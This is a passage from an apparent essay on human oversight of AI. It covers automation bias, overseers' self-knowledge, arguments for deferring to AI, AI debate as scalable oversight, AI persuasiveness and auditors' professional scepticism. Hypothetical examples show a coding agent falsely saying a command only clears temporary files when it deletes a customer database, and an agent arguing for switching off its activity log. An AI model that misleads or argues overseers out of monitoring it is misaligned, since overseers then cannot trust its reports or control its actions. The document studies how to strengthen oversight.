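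These averages are an imperfect guide to oversight. Each experiment compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone in that sample, and chance inflates the higher of two scores. Many participants were online workers with no preparation for the task, unlike the overseers this report discusses. Results also vary enormously between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. Still, the loss was large when the AI outperformed the human, as it does for a growing number of overseers. When a system errs on 2% of outputs rather than 27%, an overseer can also wrongly override far fewer correct outputs before doing more harm than good.

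### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

A prepared overseer with information of her own can do much better. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from MRI scans of 200 knees whether a ligament had ruptured. Each did so once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Beforehand, the researchers explained how reliable the tool was and showed examples of its mistakes. Clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with the tool.

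The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems can remain alert to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study as an example of that requirement failing, because automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with the tool. The percentage is correct but alarming out of context. In 8,000 readings, the tool misled clinicians who had been right on their own in 132 cases and corrected clinicians who had been wrong in 833. Automation bias makes up a large share of the remaining errors partly because the tool removed many of the others.

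The study's breakdown of outcomes also lets us apply the override limit. The tool was wrong in about 91 of every 1,000 readings. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 61 of those, so the limit was 61 false overrides, and they made about 6. That left 36 wrong diagnoses per 1,000, against 91 for the tool alone and 128 for the clinicians alone.

Even the clinicians without sports-medicine training, who were right only 79.0% of the time alone, reached 95.5% with the tool. They were less accurate than the tool when working alone, but with its help they became more accurate than the tool itself, contrary to the pattern in the meta-analysis. One likely reason is that they could read the patient's history, while the tool had only the scan. Wang and colleagues studied a single diagnosis in a laboratory, where no patient depended on the answer. Some of them also worked for the company behind the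 tool or held a patent on it. The result shows that overseers can meet the limit comfortably, though under better conditions than most hospitals provide.

### Judging one's own judgement

After the knee study, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians. All 20 denied that the tool had misled them. They knew it made mistakes but thought they could spot them.

Metacognition is a person's judgement of their own knowledge, confidence and performance. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, divide it into monitoring, which produces a feeling of confidence, and control, which uses that feeling to decide what to do next, such as looking again or handing the task over. An overseer who disagrees with a system has to compare her chance of being right in this case with the system's. She rarely knows either chance, so she has to use her confidence to estimate her own.

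Confidence can be accurate in two ways. Someone who is right on 80% of scans and says "80%" about every one is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her choose which scans to hand over. For that, she needs to be less confident about the scans she gets wrong. An overseer needs this second kind of accuracy more, because she decides case by case.

People seem to judge their overall performance badly when they work with AI. Koch reports two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in which 246 and then 452 people answered reasoning questions like those used in law school admissions. In the first experiment, people with a language model scored about 3 points above a standard baseline and overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so the more able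 participants could no longer count on judging themselves more accurately. The experiments concern total scores, so they don't show how well people knew which of their answers were wrong.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, people became more confident in their own judgement when an AI expressed high confidence, and they remained so after the AI was removed. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians who used AI support made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and that their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The clinicians reported more confidence with the AI than without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

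Overconfidence can make an overseer override an AI's outputs too often or too seldom, so it isn't enough to tell her to trust herself less. She will override too often if she overrates the opinion she formed before seeing the output, and too seldom if she overrates the answer she reached after reading it, taking the output's fluency for her own understanding.

Better self-knowledge seems to improve decisions. Von Zahn and colleagues asked 149 German estate agents to predict flat prices and 200 finance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Some first saw an explanation of how the AI generally reached its predictions, which led them to judge their own ability more accurately and to delegate more often and more effectively. The benefit appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own,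 which made them less overconfident. But participants had to choose before seeing the AI's prediction, so the study tested delegation and is only indirect evidence about catching an AI's mistakes.

### Himmelreich's argument for deferring

If overseers misjudge their own judgement, perhaps they shouldn't be the ones to decide when to override. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends this conclusion. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues roughly as follows:

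1. Human oversight of AI requires people who are good at overseeing AI.
2. People who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
3. They therefore follow the system's advice less at the very moments when following it would help most.
4. People who recognise this limitation in themselves should commit in advance to defer to the system.
5. If they fail to do so, third parties are permitted to make the commitment for them.

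The model for the fourth step is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Himmelreich concludes that humans should be out of the loop in some situations.

The third step also depends on the assumption that the system is better than the person on cases the person finds hard. That may well be true of hotel reviews. It is less plausible when cases are hard because information is missing, since the system may lack it too.

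The second and third steps also describe only one kind of mistake. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with the tool than without it across a range of cases where the tool was uncertain, even though the researchers had warned them about low-confidence diagnoses. They followed the tool too much in those cases, and committing to defer to it would have made them follow it every time.

Comparing an overseer's false overrides with her corrections tests the fourth step directly. Always deferring prevents both, so if a false override does as much harm as a correction prevents, deferring is better exactly when her false overrides would outnumber her corrections. By this test, the people judging hotel reviews should have deferred, which would have raised their accuracy from 69% to 73%, but the clinicians should not have, because deferring would have raised their errors from 36 to 91 per 1,000.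 The evidence supports Himmelreich's claim, which is only that people should be out of the loop in some situations, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy* starts from similar doubts about human judgement but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that oversight remains necessary and that institutions should build it into their structure instead of relying on a person to react to each output. This seems the better response where overseers fail because they work in poor conditions. Better conditions may not be enough where overseers have become much less accurate than the system.

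### Errors that are new

An overseer who commits in advance to deferring to a system relies on its record, which covers only the kinds of cases that have already come up. Suppose she corrects 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. If the system errs on 2% of outputs, her changes raise the number of wrong results per 1,000 from 20 to about 37, so she ought to defer. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the system starts to err on 10% of outputs. Her changes would now reduce the number of wrong results from 100 to 67. She should stop deferring once the error rate passes about 5%, but if she has stopped checking outputs, she has no way of noticing when that happens.

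When Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, he knew what the danger was and roughly when it would end, and his crew could untie him afterwards. An overseer who binds herself to accept a tool's outputs has a harder problem. She needs someone to keep testing whether the commitment is still wise, for instance by reading a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output. The commitment should also lapse whenever the system or the patients change. Under these conditions, people stop judging individual outputs but stay in charge of the system as a whole.

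People do not always do well when an AI system is given an unfamiliar case. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) that tested people and an AI system on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the system had learned from. Together they did no better than the AI alone. A new kind of error gives the overseer less reason to defer to the system, but it doesn't make her better at finding the error. She can still often recognise that the case is unusual and refuse to decide it quickly or let the system do so.

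### Errors that are shared

An AI system's errors can be correlated, meaning that it makes the same mistake in case after case. If overseers have committed to deferring to the system, all of those mistakes take effect. Judging case by case may not stop them either. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 572 clinicians assessed descriptions of hospital patients. Advice from a systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate.

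The overseer's errors may also coincide with the system's. If a radiologist misreads every scan that the tool misreads, she can't correct any of its errors, and deferring to it doesn't reduce accuracy. In the knee study the overlap was moderate. Working alone, clinicians were wrong on about 12% of the readings that the tool got right and 23% of those that it got wrong, so they could have corrected about 77% of its mistakes. Once they had seen its diagnosis, they corrected only 67%, because automation bias made their errors more like the tool's.

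A hospital could protect that independence by having the person and the system judge separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a scheme in which a second person decides if the two disagree. If a person is right with probability h and the system with probability a, and all their mistakes are independent, the scheme is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

With the average accuracies from the knee study, this comes to about 96%, roughly what the clinicians achieved with advice. With the accuracies for hotel reviews, it comes to 66%, still below the system's 73%. Independent judgement is useful only from people who are reasonably good at the task.

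Replacing the overseer with a second AI system raises the same problem. If the first system makes 20 mistakes and the second repeats 10 of them because both use the same underlying model, the second will miss at least those 10, however good it is at catching other mistakes. Bauer cites work on such shared errors by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues (both 2025), along with a caution that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected.

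### Deferring only in part

Most overseers can defer to a tool in some cases and not in others. Wang and colleagues used their readings to estimate the range in which the tool was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, then simulated hiding its diagnosis in that range. This affected 16 of the 200 scans. The number of times the tool misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while the number of times it corrected one fell from 833 to 806. Total errors fell by 8.6%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method, in which a system withholds certain predictions so that clinicians don't rely on those that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

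This keeps the most convincing part of Himmelreich's argument, that people should decide how far to trust a system before they face a difficult case. It also fits the law better than total deference. As Bauer explains, the AI Act requires that people can override a high-risk system. A hospital that forbade all overriding would therefore probably breach the Act once those duties apply, which for many systems will be in December 2027. But Wang and colleagues tested their risky range on the same readings they used to set it, so the gain may be smaller on new scans. A range based on past mistakes also doesn't protect against confident errors of a kind nobody has yet recorded.

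## Humility and independence towards a system that knows more

The clinicians in the knee study could look at the scan. An overseer often has less evidence, as when an engineer has to judge an agent's claim about a software library he has never used. It isn't obvious that one person can be both humble and independent in this position. He ought to be humble because the system is more likely to be right than he is, and independent because he can't correct the system if he only repeats its answers.

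### Humility

In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation means admitting it, taking it seriously and not getting defensive about it. A radiologist who knows she reads children's scans poorly owns this limitation if she says so and passes the scans to a colleague, but not if she keeps quiet. Baehr (2022) stresses this ownership and argues that it shows in how a person deals with others.

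People can fail to own their limitations "properly" in two ways, and *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues, 2018) names both. An arrogant radiologist overrides the tool on scans that it reads far better than she does, and explains away her misses. A servile one sees an obvious bleed that the tool has not marked and concludes that she must be mistaken. Haggard and colleagues built a questionnaire on the limitations-owning definition and found that people who scored high on humility also tended to be more assertive, so humility need not make an overseer meek.

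Robert Roberts and Jay Wood gave a rival account in *Intellectual Virtues* (2007). They describe a humble person as unusually free of vanity, arrogance and the urge to dominate, because she cares little about her own status. On this account, a radiologist who defends a wrong override to save face has too little humility. She would presumably have too much if she cared so little about her standing that she let a hurried surgeon brush aside a finding she was sure of.

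Roberts and Wood could call a radiologist humble if she has no wish to be admired, even if she has never noticed that she reads children's scans badly, but Whitcomb and colleagues could not. Whitcomb and colleagues' verdict is more useful to an employer, because her ignorance of the limitation endangers patients. But Roberts and Wood help to explain why people fail to own limitations they could easily discover.

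Owning one's limitations is not enough either. A radiologist could list hers accurately and still defer too much, because she forgets that she has the patient's history and the tool doesn't. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma write in *Computer Says* that humility in doctors who work with AI does not mean playing down their expertise without good reason, and that it is worth little without competence. They think a doctor should treat disagreement with the system as a sign that the case is uncertain, and re-examine both her own assumptions and the system's.

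### Open-mindedness and autonomy

Jason Baehr describes open-mindedness as the willingness and ability to step back from one's own view and take another seriously. It differs from humility, because an expert with no relevant limitation can still take a student's view seriously. A closed-minded engineer who has decided that coding agents can't do database work rejects an agent's changes without reading them. A credulous engineer believes every explanation the agent gives, even when the second contradicts the first.

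Intellectual autonomy is the disposition to think for oneself, which includes deciding well when to rely on others. An engineer with too little of it asks the agent whether its code is safe and checks no further. Graeff (2026), in *AI's Humility Problem*, suggests why this is tempting: generative AI lets people use knowledge that is beyond them without helping them see where their own understanding ends. An engineer with too much autonomy works everything out from scratch and asks nobody, so he finishes little and misses what a colleague could have quickly told him.

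Excessive autonomy can look like a virtue. Jarczewski and Riggs, in *Socializing Virtue Epistemology*, point out that traditional theories tend to assume that a virtuous person achieves the result by herself and for herself. Neither assumption fits an overseer. A radiologist and her AI tool reach the right diagnosis together, and the patient benefits. She is better described as autonomous if she has judged how far to rely on the tool and would rely on it less if she found reason to, since autonomy in her job can't mean working alone.

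### Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski, whose strict definition of virtue came up earlier, has also given deference its best-known philosophical defence. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012) she adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. Roughly, someone is an authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The fact that the authority believes something then replaces your other reasons for and against it, and is not simply added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Applied to AI, it seems to make oversight empty:

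1. A system that an overseer has good reason to think more reliable than herself is an authority for her.
2. An authority's view replaces one's own reasons on the matter.
3. A humble overseer acknowledges that the system is more reliable.
4. She therefore has no reasons of her own left for rejecting any of its outputs.
5. Oversight requires her to reject some outputs for reasons of her own.
6. So a humble overseer of such a system cannot oversee it.

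As with the hotel reviews, some arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time about whether a scan shows a bleed, and the overseer is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the tool is right in 83% of their disagreements.

The argument depends on reliability, so its first premise can stand even though Zagzebski has people in mind, and even if AI systems cannot have knowledge at all, as Starke and colleagues hold. A thermometer has no knowledge either, but a parent would be foolish to give their own guess at a child's temperature the same weight as the reading. A more useful reply than attacking the first premise is that authority is limited to a subject. A tool that finds bleeds on scans is no authority on what happened to this patient last year.

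The main critics attack pre-emption itself. Jennifer Lackey, in "Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert" (2021), argues that we should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, to weigh with everything else we know. Katherine Dormandy has also argued that one's own reasons can still count alongside the authority's. Lackey worries about an expert who abuses a follower's trust. If the expert's word has replaced all of the follower's own reasons, the follower has no way to recognise an outrageous claim. An engineer who deferred to his agent in this way would have no reason to doubt its statement that a command only clears temporary files, even if he could see that it deletes the customer database.

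Zagzebski can fairly answer that a judgement that someone is an authority is always open to revision, and that the engineer should now revise his. But this answer lets his own reading of the command count against the agent's statement after all, at least when the reading is clear enough. The ordinary case remains in dispute, in which the overseer has a decent reason to disagree and no reason to think that the system has broken down.

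Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time when it marks a bleed, so the odds are 19 to 1 in its favour. The radiologist finds a scan from two years ago that shows the same pale patch. If such a match is 50 times as likely with a harmless deposit as with a fresh bleed, the odds are now 50 to 19 that the tool is wrong, a probability of about 72%. On the total-evidence view she should override it. Under strict pre-emption she should accept the tool's finding. If she had only a vague impression that favoured a harmless deposit by 3 to 1, she should accept the finding on both views. On the total-evidence view, she should therefore defer to a good system most of the time, but she can still check it.

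Under pre-emption, the overseer can still test whether the system deserves its authority, for instance by auditing a sample of its outputs, but she can't use her own reasons about a particular patient to correct the system's output for that patient.

The best argument for pre-emption is that people weigh evidence badly. Someone who treats a 3-to-1 impression as 50-to-1 evidence would do better to stop weighing evidence. Himmelreich's commitment in advance rests on the same idea. People can also count the same evidence twice. If the tool has analysed the pale patch, its output already reflects how the patch looks, and her own impression adds information only to the extent that her mistakes differ from the tool's. The old scan adds much more, because the tool was never given it.

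This suggests that a humble overseer could give little weight to reasons the system has already taken into account and full weight to those it lacked. She can notice that the tool was never given the old scan without thinking highly of herself. The second premise of the argument above is then false, but only for overseers who have some evidence the system lacks.

### Judging between two systems that know more

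Some overseers have no such evidence. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell which argument had been refuted.

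The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for a correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Readers who had not seen the whole text were no better at choosing the correct answer with the arguments than without them. The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and that didn't help either.

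Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the exchange longer and more interactive. Their debaters, many from New York University's debating team, argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Software verified any passage they quoted. The judge could question both sides and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, some judges dealt with a single adviser, whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with AI debaters.

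Later experiments tested judges on real-world questions about which they already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

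| Experiment | Right without arguments | Right after a lone adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI arguing | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

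Debate beat the lone adviser in every case except with the AI debaters of 2023. The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate group, which gives a margin of error around 58% of about 47% to 68%. Debate improved these judges' results from a low starting point, but they may still have done no better than chance.

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge something to check. Judges were most accurate where software certified the quotations, less accurate where the AI systems cited sources, and least accurate where Carro and colleagues' debaters only argued their case, in three turns of up to 100 words. The comparison is loose because the questions and judges also differed, but it suggests that an overseer should ask a system for evidence she can verify before asking for a better argument.

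Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing from a lone adviser. Someone with no knowledge who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges with a lone adviser did.

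### What the judge contributes

None of these experiments measured humility or open-mindedness, so the evidence on the judge's own qualities is indirect. Michael and colleagues found that judges differed widely in skill. The two best got every debate between people right, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that is luck, since most judges saw few debates and some would score highly by chance. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed less from one another in debates than with a lone adviser, which suggests that a good procedure can partly make up for a weaker judge. They had also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with others and explained their decisions best, so their 88% accuracy figure comes from a selected group.

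Michael and colleagues analysed debates in which the judge was mistaken. In a third of them, the judge had ended the session too early, either after one round or straight after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final line of thought. This looks like a failure of character as much as of skill, close to the need for immediate certainty that virtue epistemologists list among the vices. But each extra round carried a small points penalty, so some judges may have misjudged whether another round was worth it. Extra rounds may matter most to judges who know least. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used AI systems as judges, found that a further rebuttal helped a weakened judge but not the standard one.

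Humility was riskier when judges had only one adviser. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who started with the right answer, those who reported low confidence in it gave it up 41% of the time after talking to a lone adviser, compared with 27% for the confident ones. After a debate, where somebody defended the right answer, the figures were 12% and 13% respectively.

### When open-mindedness becomes a weakness

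Rahman and colleagues also recorded how judges responded when a lone adviser contradicted them. When the adviser was right, 74.7% of judges ended up with the right answer. When the adviser was wrong, 50.7% gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The judges could only just tell good objections from bad ones, with a sensitivity of about 0.65 in signal detection theory.

These rates show when it pays to listen. If the adviser is right in a share r of disagreements, a judge who hears it out and then decides will be right with probability

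0.747r + 0.493(1 − r).

Suppose a judge and her adviser disagree, and the adviser is right with probability r. She is right with probability 1 − r if she ignores the advice and r if she always defers. Listening and then deciding is better than both only when r is between about 40% and 66%. In the experiment r was 37%, because the researchers made the adviser wrong half the time, and accuracy in these disagreements fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. The tool described earlier was right in 83% of disagreements, so judges like these would do better to defer to it.

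The exact range would shift with a system whose record the judge knew. But it is narrow because the judges could barely tell right advice from wrong, and being more open to the adviser would not widen it. An open-minded overseer who can't assess what she hears has to rely on the adviser being right.

AI systems are now very good at persuading people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy issues. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with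 between 24% and 34% after talking to a person.

Changing a policy opinion does not prove that someone is gullible, because such opinions are not right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. The findings on factual claims are more relevant to oversight. A conversation's persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in it, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Listeners also did not notice falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

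An overseer's position differs from that of these listeners in several ways. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, which hospitals and software firms don't do. The researchers also didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a machine. Probably few of the listeners were experts on the issue, and none was responsible for the result. But a coding agent's long explanation of why its change is safe is the same kind of text, and the engineer reading it may know no more about the library than those listeners knew about policy.

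When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to messages of about 55 words and delays of about 90 seconds, it lost its persuasive advantage over debaters who had trained against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. An overseer could similarly ask a system for only the one or two claims on which its conclusion depends. If each claim took two minutes to check, 37 would take her well over an hour and two would take four minutes. Brevity helps by leaving her time to check claims, but it would not by itself make her a better judge, because it weakens good arguments as well as bad ones.

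She can also ask a second system to argue the other side, though one built on the same model may share the first one's mistakes. Another option is to have several people judge separately. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges talk to each other afterwards added nothing. A single overseer can come closest to this by noting her own view before she reads the system's. The effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this took five to ten months, which is too slow to help her.

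Perhaps an overseer should treat some questions as closed. Heather Battaly has argued that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in an environment full of falsehoods, where engaging with every claim would make a person lose knowledge she already has. An engineer could decide in advance not to switch off an AI agent's activity log, whatever explanation the agent gives. If the agent offers an excellent reason, he takes it to a colleague instead of weighing it himself. He will sometimes refuse a sensible request this way, but this does little harm if a colleague can reverse the refusal the same afternoon.

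## Scepticism and the courage to intervene

An engineer who suspects that an agent's command is dangerous may still approve it because he is behind schedule, unsure how to explain a delay to his manager, or afraid of looking foolish if the command turns out to be harmless. Attention and good judgement can lead an overseer to a well-founded doubt, but they don't ensure that he will act on it.

Distrusting a system in general isn't enough either. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. On average they thought about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, three times the true figure of 6%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong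 instructions it gave, even though the instruments contradicted all six. Some probably never looked at the instruments, so they had no reason to doubt those particular instructions.

### Courage, integrity and stubbornness

In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), Jason Baehr defines intellectual courage as, roughly, a disposition to persist in pursuing an intellectual goal such as truth despite an apparent threat to one's own well-being. A radiologist shows it if she keeps investigating a tool's odd results after the head of department, who chose the tool, has told her to drop the matter. Moral courage is a readiness to do what one judges to be right despite such a threat. She shows it if she then suspends the tool. A person can have one kind of courage without the other. The radiologist might investigate the pattern in private for weeks but never dare to report it. A colleague might be willing to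 suspend a tool despite the risk to himself, yet avoid any inquiry that might prove him wrong.

Stephen Carter's *Integrity* (1996) describes integrity as working out what is right, acting on it even at personal cost, and saying openly that one is doing so. Overseers of AI can easily overlook the last part. A radiologist who corrects an AI tool's mistakes but records them as agreements to avoid an argument protects today's patients, but hides the errors from the senior radiologist who is looking for patterns.

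Courage requires a real or apparent threat. If a radiologist can override an AI tool with one click and nobody minds, she needs competence but not courage.

A stubborn overseer can look like a courageous one because both resist pressure, but the courageous one still responds to good reasons. Suppose a surgeon tells the radiologist that her query is delaying his operations, and then mentions that the patient had an injection of contrast dye that morning, which can look like blood on a scan. A stubborn radiologist would dismiss both remarks, whereas a courageous one would not let the delay change her finding but would look at the scan again because of the dye.

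Habitual overriding is a different fault, and it can occur without any pressure. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel "needed". An engineer who rejects every tenth command to show that he is paying attention isn't being brave. False overrides also do harm, so the number of times someone intervenes is a poor measure of their courage.

### Professional scepticism

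Financial auditors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Most of the accounts they check are broadly right, the client usually has a plausible explanation for anything odd, and extra checks use up time and goodwill. Auditors call the disposition they need professional scepticism. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer, 2019) follows the American audit regulator in defining it as an attitude that combines a questioning mind with critical assessment of the evidence. The standard in force at the time also required auditors to assume neither that managers were dishonest nor that their honesty was beyond question.

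Auditors don't fully agree on what professional scepticism means, as six large accounting firms acknowledged in the Global Public Policy Committee's *Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism* (2013). One dispute is whether a sceptical auditor starts from a neutral position or starts by presuming that something is wrong.

Neutrality seems a better starting point than scepticism for an overseer of AI. If she wants to err on the side of safety, she can override the tool on less evidence without pretending that it is wrong more often than it is. That pretence would also distort her other decisions, such as how many outputs to sample.

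Kathy Hurtt published a scale in 2010 that measures professional scepticism as a lasting trait. Auditors rate how well 30 statements describe them, and the statements cover six characteristics:

- a questioning mind
- suspension of judgement until there is enough evidence
- a search for knowledge
- interpersonal understanding, which includes seeing why someone might mislead an auditor
- autonomy, or deciding for oneself
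- self-esteem, in the sense of enough confidence to resist persuasion and challenge others.

The first three concern how an auditor handles evidence, and the last two whether she can act on what she finds. An auditor strong in the first three but weak in the last two would spot a suspicious invoice, trace it through the books, and then drop the matter when the finance director became annoyed. An overseer could fail in the same way. Interpersonal understanding applies less directly to overseers, though they do need to know how an AI system tends to go wrong and what its explanations leave out.

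Hurtt's scale does not quite measure courage. A very self-confident auditor may feel no threat when she contradicts a client, so an anxious auditor who does the same shows more courage. The scale also relies on self-report, and someone who has rarely faced pressure may sincerely believe that she stands up to it.

Circumstances affect scepticism too. The International Federation of Accountants describes a 2015 study by Robinson and colleagues that treated scepticism as both a trait and a temporary state. When the risk in an audit rose, auditors low in the trait increased their sceptical behaviour more than those high in it. A warning that a tool has just changed may therefore most help overseers who are least sceptical by nature.

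### When a justified doubt finds nothing

In 2016 Joseph Brazel and three co-authors published a study of how audit supervisors treat junior staff who follow up a reasonable doubt. They asked 96 audit seniors, who lead teams of junior auditors, to evaluate an imaginary staff member called Sam. They later repeated the experiment with 89 more experienced seniors from two large firms.

Sam notices that a sporting goods division's revenue has risen by 7% while its workforce and production space have each shrunk by about 20%. Sam investigates, does extra testing and goes well over budget. The division turns out to have moved some of its operations overseas. Some of the seniors read that the accounts were correct, and the others read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early. Sam's reasons for investigating were the same in both versions.

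The seniors rated Sam's performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations). Sam's average rating was 3.26 after finding a misstatement and 1.65 after finding none. The original study's figures for the comparable condition were almost identical, at 3.18 and 1.69. Researchers call this gap the outcome effect. In the repeated experiment it was nearly one standard deviation, and it depended entirely on whether Sam found a misstatement, which Sam could not have known when deciding to investigate.

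The effect has proved hard to remove. In the original study, it persisted when Sam consulted the supervisor along the way and when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. In the repeat study, some seniors saw a note in the budget file that explained why the testing had been necessary. When Sam had found nothing, seniors who saw the note gave an average rating of 1.67, compared with 1.63 from those who didn't.

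Brazel and colleagues describe the lower rating as a penalty, which is a little strong, because even a fruitless investigation scored above "met expectations". They also didn't test how seniors would rate Sam for ignoring the warning sign, and whether scepticism helps an auditor's rating depends on that comparison. If one such investigation in five finds a misstatement, a sceptical auditor can expect an average rating of about 1.97. If seniors give a higher rating to someone who finishes on time and never investigates, staff have a reason to ignore warning signs.

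Even a well-judged override will often turn out to be wrong. In the earlier table, the overseer with a threshold of 1 to 1 made 227 overrides, and 143 of them were false. That threshold is right when a missed error does nine times the harm of a false override, but a manager who judged her one override at a time would still criticise her for nearly two in three. A single false override is very little evidence about her judgement, though her overall record does provide some evidence. If 95% of her overrides were false, her manager would have good reason to ask whether she was overriding out of habit.

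Rewarding people for reasonable doubts that come to nothing can backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, found that auditors who received such a reward could become less sceptical in later tasks that contained warning signs. According to NC State University's summary (2021), auditors saw the reward as better than they had expected and then became cautious about risking what they had gained. They became less sensitive to warning signs, and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. When a supervisor rewarded fruitless scepticism consistently, however, auditors became more sceptical. An overseer whose manager thanks her once for a careful false alarm may think she was lucky, but she can rely on thanks that come every time.

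### What an override costs the overseer

Besides supervisors' reactions, having to explain an override can deter overseers from intervening, since accepting an output needs no explanation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if she doubts that she could explain herself well.

A simple model shows how such costs add up. Let q be the probability she gives to the output being wrong, B the blame she expects for a false override, A the blame for accepting a wrong output, s the chance that anyone traces a wrong acceptance back to her, and R the trouble of writing the report. If she considered only her own interests, she would override when

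q × s × A > (1 − q) × B + R,

which is the same as

q > (B + R)/(B + s × A).

Suppose a missed error and a false override do equal harm, so she should override whenever q is above 50%. The table starts with blame of 10 for either mistake, adds one other burden at a time, and applies the resulting threshold to the overseer from the earlier table, who faces 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. The values for all of these burdens, including blame, are invented.

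| Her situation | How sure she must be | Errors corrected | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, every mistake traced, no report | 50% | 46 | 70 |
| A report after each override, costing 2 | 60% | 38 | 71 |
| Also, only half of wrong acceptances traced to her | 80% | 21 | 81 |
| Also, twice the blame for a false override | 88% | 14 | 87 |

In the last row she corrects fewer than a third as many errors as in the first, although her skill is the same. She would look inattentive or badly trained to an employer, but neither rest nor training would help. If wrong overrides and wrong acceptances again carried equal blame, but only one wrong acceptance in five was traced to her, she would gain nothing by overriding even when she was certain.

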